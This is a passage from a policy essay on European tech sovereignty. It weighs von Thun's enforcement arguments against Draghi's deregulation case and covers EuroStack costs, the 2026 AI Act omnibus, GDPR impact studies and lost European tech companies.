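With stronger enforcement, the Commission could act against the unfair terms that keep customers with AWS and Azure, and merger authorities could block some takeovers. Neither step would do much about the chips, so a large share of the money would leave Europe even if regulators did everything von Thun asks.

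Control of the infrastructure matters more than who receives the money. Chips in a European data centre keep working if relations with Washington worsen, although replacements may become harder to buy. A model that runs on an American company's servers can become unavailable the same evening, as Fable 5 did. Public funding therefore achieves more when it buys American chips for machines under European control than when it rents the same chips from Amazon, even if Nvidia earns as much from both.

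Von Thun's claim that regulators need local alternatives is only partly right. The Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants even though Europe has no major phone operating system. Alternatives probably matter more when a company can credibly threaten to withdraw a service. A threat to withdraw cloud computing would be far more frightening than a threat to delay a phone feature.

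The Schwarz Group committed its billions without state funding and before the Commission had designated any cloud provider, so von Thun's suggestion that one could argue determined enforcement is a prerequisite for a strong European technology industry needs qualifying. He also concedes that when enforcement has created openings, American companies have been much better at using them. That is a good reason to combine enforcement with investment, since money and policy reform alone have not rebalanced Europe's relationship with the US giants, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. But even if Europe does both, the main winners could be different American companies.

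### Cost, protection and the choice of layer

Estimates of EuroStack's cost range from €300 billion to over €5 trillion, the higher figure coming from Chamber of Progress, a US trade group (Fortune, 2025). Spread over ten years, the lower estimate comes to €30 billion a year, or about €67 per EU resident, and the higher one to more than €1,100 per resident each year. Chamber of Progress is backed by companies that EuroStack would compete with, so it has an incentive to estimate high, while EuroStack's supporters have an incentive to estimate low. The seventeenfold gap also suggests that the two sides are not pricing the same thing. Building some capacity at every layer is much cheaper than replacing everything Europeans now buy from the United States, and EuroStack's supporters would do well to say how much capacity is enough.

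A duty to buy European looks cheaper because the buyers bear the cost. If a European cloud service costs 20% more than an American one, a hospital that spends €1 million on it gets computing that would cost about €833,000 from the American provider. The extra cost might be worth it to protect against being cut off from American services. But suppliers with guaranteed customers have less reason to improve, and the contracts would probably go mostly to companies that are already large, as the €1.2 billion in cloud aid did. Von Thun's own warning about national champions is therefore a good argument against a badly designed purchasing rule. Splitting contracts among several suppliers and requiring interoperability would reduce these risks.

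MCC Brussels (2026), a think tank with roots in Hungary's conservative movement, rejects digital sovereignty as a "category mistake" and accuses the EU of chasing "digital autarky", meaning complete self-sufficiency. The accusation describes von Thun's position poorly, since he argues for an open and decentralised digital economy. It is fairer as a warning that purchasing rules could lead towards autarky if each affected industry asks for its own.

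Supporters of European technology also disagree about where to spend. *Europe 2031* argues that frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, matter most. The Anthropic order supports this view, because it withdrew models but not chips or cloud services. EuroStack spreads its €300 billion over seven layers, and a Europe with sound networks and cloud services but no leading model would have been just as exposed that June. But a frontier model needs huge amounts of computing power, and a developer who rents it from an American company still depends on that company. The most sensible priority is probably computing under European control, together with models that can run on it, even if they are somewhat behind the best. That would mean postponing much of EuroStack.

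### Where the money and the laws stand

EU ambitions have grown considerably since von Thun's 2024 essay. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The total covers only AI and is two-thirds of the EuroStack estimate, but about €150 billion of it is private pledges. Investors will decide where most of the money goes, and the total does not exclude spending on American cloud services.

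On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. The announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), lists two proposed laws, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Table.Media describes the approach as deliberately indirect, relying on standards, demand and open source rather than strict protectionism. The approach is closer to the industry letter's emphasis on customers than to a €300 billion building programme.

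An article in Tech Policy Press complained that hype about AI had obscured the questions of which technology Europe should develop, by whom and for what purpose. Von Thun had made a similar complaint about the supercomputers two years earlier. In August 2026, he wrote in the launch essay of his newsletter, The Nexus, that Europe now understood its dependence much better but that its solutions "continue to fall short", and that some risked being "deeply counterproductive". He also pointed to Europe's fragmented economy, citing an IMF estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a 110% tariff on services. If that is even roughly right, a French cloud company would struggle to grow in Germany regardless of how the Commission regulates Amazon.

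The two proposed laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. If they take as long as the DMA did, the EU will adopt them around March 2028.

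## His case against deregulation after the Draghi report

The EU has been quicker to loosen its digital rules than to build alternatives to US technology. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the part that amends the AI Act was law by July 2026. Von Thun thinks this deregulation rests on a wrong explanation of why Europe has so few large technology companies. Its supporters usually take that explanation from Mario Draghi, whose own account was more complicated.

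### What Draghi wrote

In 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for his personal view of how Europe could compete, which he gave in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). EU labour productivity had fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80% by the time he wrote. Draghi argued that this was mainly because Europe had missed the internet boom. Outside the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years.

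Draghi did blame regulation for part of this. He counted around 100 EU technology laws and over 270 regulators, and argued that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. The count is less alarming than it sounds, since it averages about ten regulators per country and doesn't measure what any of them costs. He wanted to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can follow, and to let start-ups register under a single EU-wide legal form. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he called the ambitions behind the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) praiseworthy in principle. He worried that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI.

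Much of Draghi's programme had little to do with deregulation. He wanted investment to rise by around five percentage points of GDP, partly through joint EU funding. That increase would be at least twice what the Marshall Plan added after the war.

Draghi and von Thun disagree more sharply about size. Draghi worries more that Europe's companies are too small than that companies are too big, which is von Thun's concern. Draghi wanted to make it easier for telecoms companies to merge, and to shield companies from competition law when they pool data to train AI models. He also thought it was too late to build challengers to the big US cloud providers, and wanted Europe to keep its own industry only for sensitive services. Even so, he did not oppose enforcement, and the longer second part of his report proposes a new power for the Commission to investigate whole markets and impose remedies.

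### From the report to the omnibus

In January 2025 the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, its road map for carrying out Draghi's recommendations. It soon shelved draft rules on liability for AI. Thirteen member states signed a declaration asking for digital rules that were "deregulated where possible", according to Tech Policy Press' *What's Behind Europe's Push to "Simplify" Tech Regulation?*

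In a speech on 16 September 2025, Draghi went further than his report and called for a radical simplification of the GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's next stage, the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission therefore had grounds for invoking him when it proposed the omnibus two months later. But it started with a part of his programme that costs governments very little. According to ÖGfE's *More Competitiveness and a New Industrial Strategy for Europe* (2025), an Austrian policy brief published in November, the EU had fully implemented around 10% of his proposals. The AI part of the omnibus went from proposal to signature in under eight months, whereas by Draghi's count an EU law takes 19 months on average.

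That part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the main changes:

- **High-risk systems:** Duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.
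- **Smaller companies:** More of them get simpler paperwork and lower penalties.
- **Staff training:** Companies must take steps to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure it.
- **New bans:** The Act now prohibits using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.
- **Supervision:** The Commission's AI Office gains powers over some systems built on general-purpose models, and over AI in the largest platforms and search engines.

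Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Von Thun had accused the Commission of rushing to "water down" the Act. His phrase describes the delay fairly well, but the last two changes make the law stricter. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) made the opposite complaint, that the changes were mostly cosmetic and Brussels had only gained time. White & Case likewise told businesses that the extension would not materially reduce the work required.

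The GDPR changes are still proposals. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that a company could treat some records as outside the law if it could not itself identify the people in them. Data protection authorities objected, and member states' governments rejected the change in October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The governments would still let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. On the omnibus's first anniversary, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un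 an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

### Whether the rules caused the gap

Von Thun set out his argument with Schaake in April 2025 and alone that December. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Europe fell behind the United States long before the GDPR or the AI Act existed.
2. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are too recent for anyone to judge their effects.
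3. The Commission rarely used its powers against the largest companies, which crushed or bought promising European rivals.
4. Loosening the rules will therefore help the giants more than it helps start-ups.

Draghi's figures support the claim about timing. He too dates the divergence to the mid-1990s, and his comparison of productivity growth covers 2000 to 2019. The GDPR applied for only the last 19 months of that period.

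But a law can keep a gap open without having created it. The GDPR's late arrival also doesn't rule out European regulation in general as a cause, since the EU had adopted an earlier data protection law in 1995. EPICENTER's *Europes TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from a network of free-market think tanks, blames constant rule changes and the "precautionary principle", the idea that companies must prove a product safe before anyone may use it. It draws on warnings from 2016, before the GDPR applied. A habit of regulating cautiously could well be older than any of the laws von Thun names, so his point about dates does not answer this objection. Such a habit is very hard to measure, though, and the count of laws and regulators that EPICENTER takes from Draghi does not measure it.

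Von Thun is right that it is too soon to blame the AI Act, and the delay means this will remain true for some time. For the same reason, it is too soon to credit the Act with helping Europe offer an alternative to Silicon Valley's business models, which he and Schaake, writing in Social Europe, hoped it would do.

### What the GDPR has cost

Von Thun concedes that small businesses have struggled to comply with the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, but thinks it takes "a large leap of logic" to blame the law for the weakness of Europe's technology sector.

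The evidence of harm is stronger than that concession suggests. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), found that after GDPR took effect, European start-ups received fewer investments, and less money in each, relative to American ones. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

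Draghi used a different estimate in his September 2025 speech, saying that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. The figure matches the one in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), in which Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider and found that European companies cut the data they stored by 26% relative to similar American companies.

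None of this explains a gap that opened in the 1990s. The investment study covers only a few months after the GDPR took effect. The app study measures what people could install, regardless of who made it, so it is weak evidence about European developers. A 20% rise in the cost of data is much smaller than a 20% rise in a company's total costs. The studies do show that the GDPR made it harder to start and run a business that depends on data, which was already difficult in Europe. They leave out the value of the privacy people gained, so they cannot settle whether the law was worth it.

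A more serious problem for von Thun is that the GDPR, which he defends against deregulation, helped the companies he most wants to weaken, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of them for EU visitors and were more likely to drop small suppliers, which increased the relative share of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

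### The companies that Europe lost

Von Thun names four companies to show what weak enforcement has cost. He says that large technology firms crushed Aptoide and bought the others.

| Company | What happened | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Aptoide, a Portuguese app store | It complained to the Commission in 2014 that Google was obstructing rival app stores on Android | The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android in 2018, mainly for other conduct. A Portuguese court ruled for Aptoide the same year |
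| iZettle, a Swedish payments company | PayPal bought it in 2018 for $2.2 billion | The UK competition authority investigated and cleared the deal in 2019 |
| Skype, whose software Estonian engineers built | eBay bought it in 2005. Microsoft bought it in 2011 for $8.5 billion and closed it in 2025 | The Commission cleared Microsoft's purchase without conditions |
| DeepMind, a British AI laboratory | Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million | The Commission did not review the deal |

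Aptoide is a good example of slow enforcement, since four years is a long wait for a small company. But Google did not destroy it, and Aptoide also benefited early from the rules von Thun favours. The DMA forced Apple to allow competing app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Aptoide opened one in 2024.

The iZettle example is weak because PayPal is not a gatekeeper and a competition authority examined the deal in depth while Britain was still in the EU. Skype fits better, because the Commission could have blocked Microsoft's purchase but chose not to. But American investors already controlled Skype by then, so blocking the sale would not have kept it European.

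DeepMind is the most serious loss of the four, and it does not fit his explanation. EU merger control depends mainly on turnover, and DeepMind had almost none, so the Commission had no ordinary way to review the acquisition, however determined it was. That gap remains. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission cannot review a deal at the request of a national authority that cannot review the deal itself. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about their acquisitions, but doesn't let it block them.

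Von Thun writes that the Commission has the authority to block "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young rival to get rid of it, but has rarely used that authority. The Commission often lacks it, however, when the company being bought has little revenue. Europe would therefore need a new merger rule as well as a Commission more willing to block deals. The rule could perhaps be based on the price of a deal, as in Germany and Austria. It would also discourage some investment in start-ups, because many investors back them in the hope of selling them to a larger company.

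### Who gains from looser rules

Draghi thinks heavy rules favour large foreign companies, while von Thun thinks loosening them does. Both can be right, because rules burden companies in different ways.

A rule requiring €100,000 of paperwork a year would cost a start-up with sales of €1 million a tenth of its revenue, but the amount would be negligible for Meta, so abolishing the rule would help the start-up. But abolishing a rule that stops companies from using their customers' data for a new purpose would help Meta far more, because Meta has hundreds of millions of European users and the start-up might have a few thousand.

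The AI Act changes mostly concern paperwork. A ten-person company that sells recruitment software gets 16 more months to comply and simpler documentation. The developers of the largest models gain less, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. A separate package, Omnibus IV, is also meant to help smaller companies. The Commission's 2025 proposal would exempt most companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping certain GDPR records. Parliament voted on the package in November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

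It is unclear whether letting companies train AI on personal data would help Meta most. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 under the existing GDPR, after a German court refused to stop it, and could bear the legal risk. A start-up that trains on text from the open web faces the same legal uncertainty with far fewer lawyers, so a clearer rule might help it more.

Von Thun's claim would be much stronger if the omnibus loosened the DMA, which binds only the largest companies, but the omnibus does not amend it. An argument about unstable rules, which he does not make, may be a better one against the omnibus. Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), from the Belgian firm of the technologist Robin Berjon, argues that unreliable rules favour incumbents because they can absorb the uncertainty. EU governments gave the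 changes to the AI Act their final approval only on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). By then, a small company preparing for the Act's August 2026 deadline had probably paid for much of the work. EPICENTER's complaint about constant change also applies here, although EPICENTER wants far less regulation than von Thun does.

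### Fragmented markets and shallow capital

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, instead attributes the gap mainly to Europe's divided digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, cautious business culture and difficulty attracting talent. Bankruptcy law matters more in technology than in most industries because most start-ups fail. If failure can burden a founder for years, fewer people will start companies, and fewer of those who fail will try again.

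Draghi reports that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%. He attributes this shortage of capital partly to the EU's divided market. A company that has to meet different rules in each country grows more slowly, so it has less use for a large investment and investors have less reason to offer one. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. If Draghi is right, putting more public money into venture funds would achieve little until the market is less divided.

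Von Thun accepts much of this. He says that American companies' greater success in using the openings that enforcement created "probably reflects" the causes Bradford lists, and that weak enforcement "compounded the problem". Yet earlier in the same article he simply attributes Europe's failure to produce competitive technology firms to weak enforcement. The more modest claim, that weak enforcement made an existing problem worse, is much easier to believe. Stricter enforcement could have given Aptoide, a Portuguese company, a fairer chance on Android, but its home market would still have been much smaller than America's.

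His agreement with Bradford also commits him to some simplification of the rules. He told Tech Policy Press that technology companies find it harder to grow in Europe because its 27 member states have "their own national regulatory regimes". This is a complaint about regulation, but the remedy is a single set of rules across the EU rather than weaker rules. The GDPR was supposed to provide this for data protection, but national authorities still enforce it and do not always apply it in the same way.

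In the omnibus, the Commission proposed a small improvement, a single EU portal where companies would report cyberattacks. In October 2026, the governments chose separate national entry points instead, according to White. They had asked for simpler rules, but a company that operates across Europe may still have to report a single attack through several portals.
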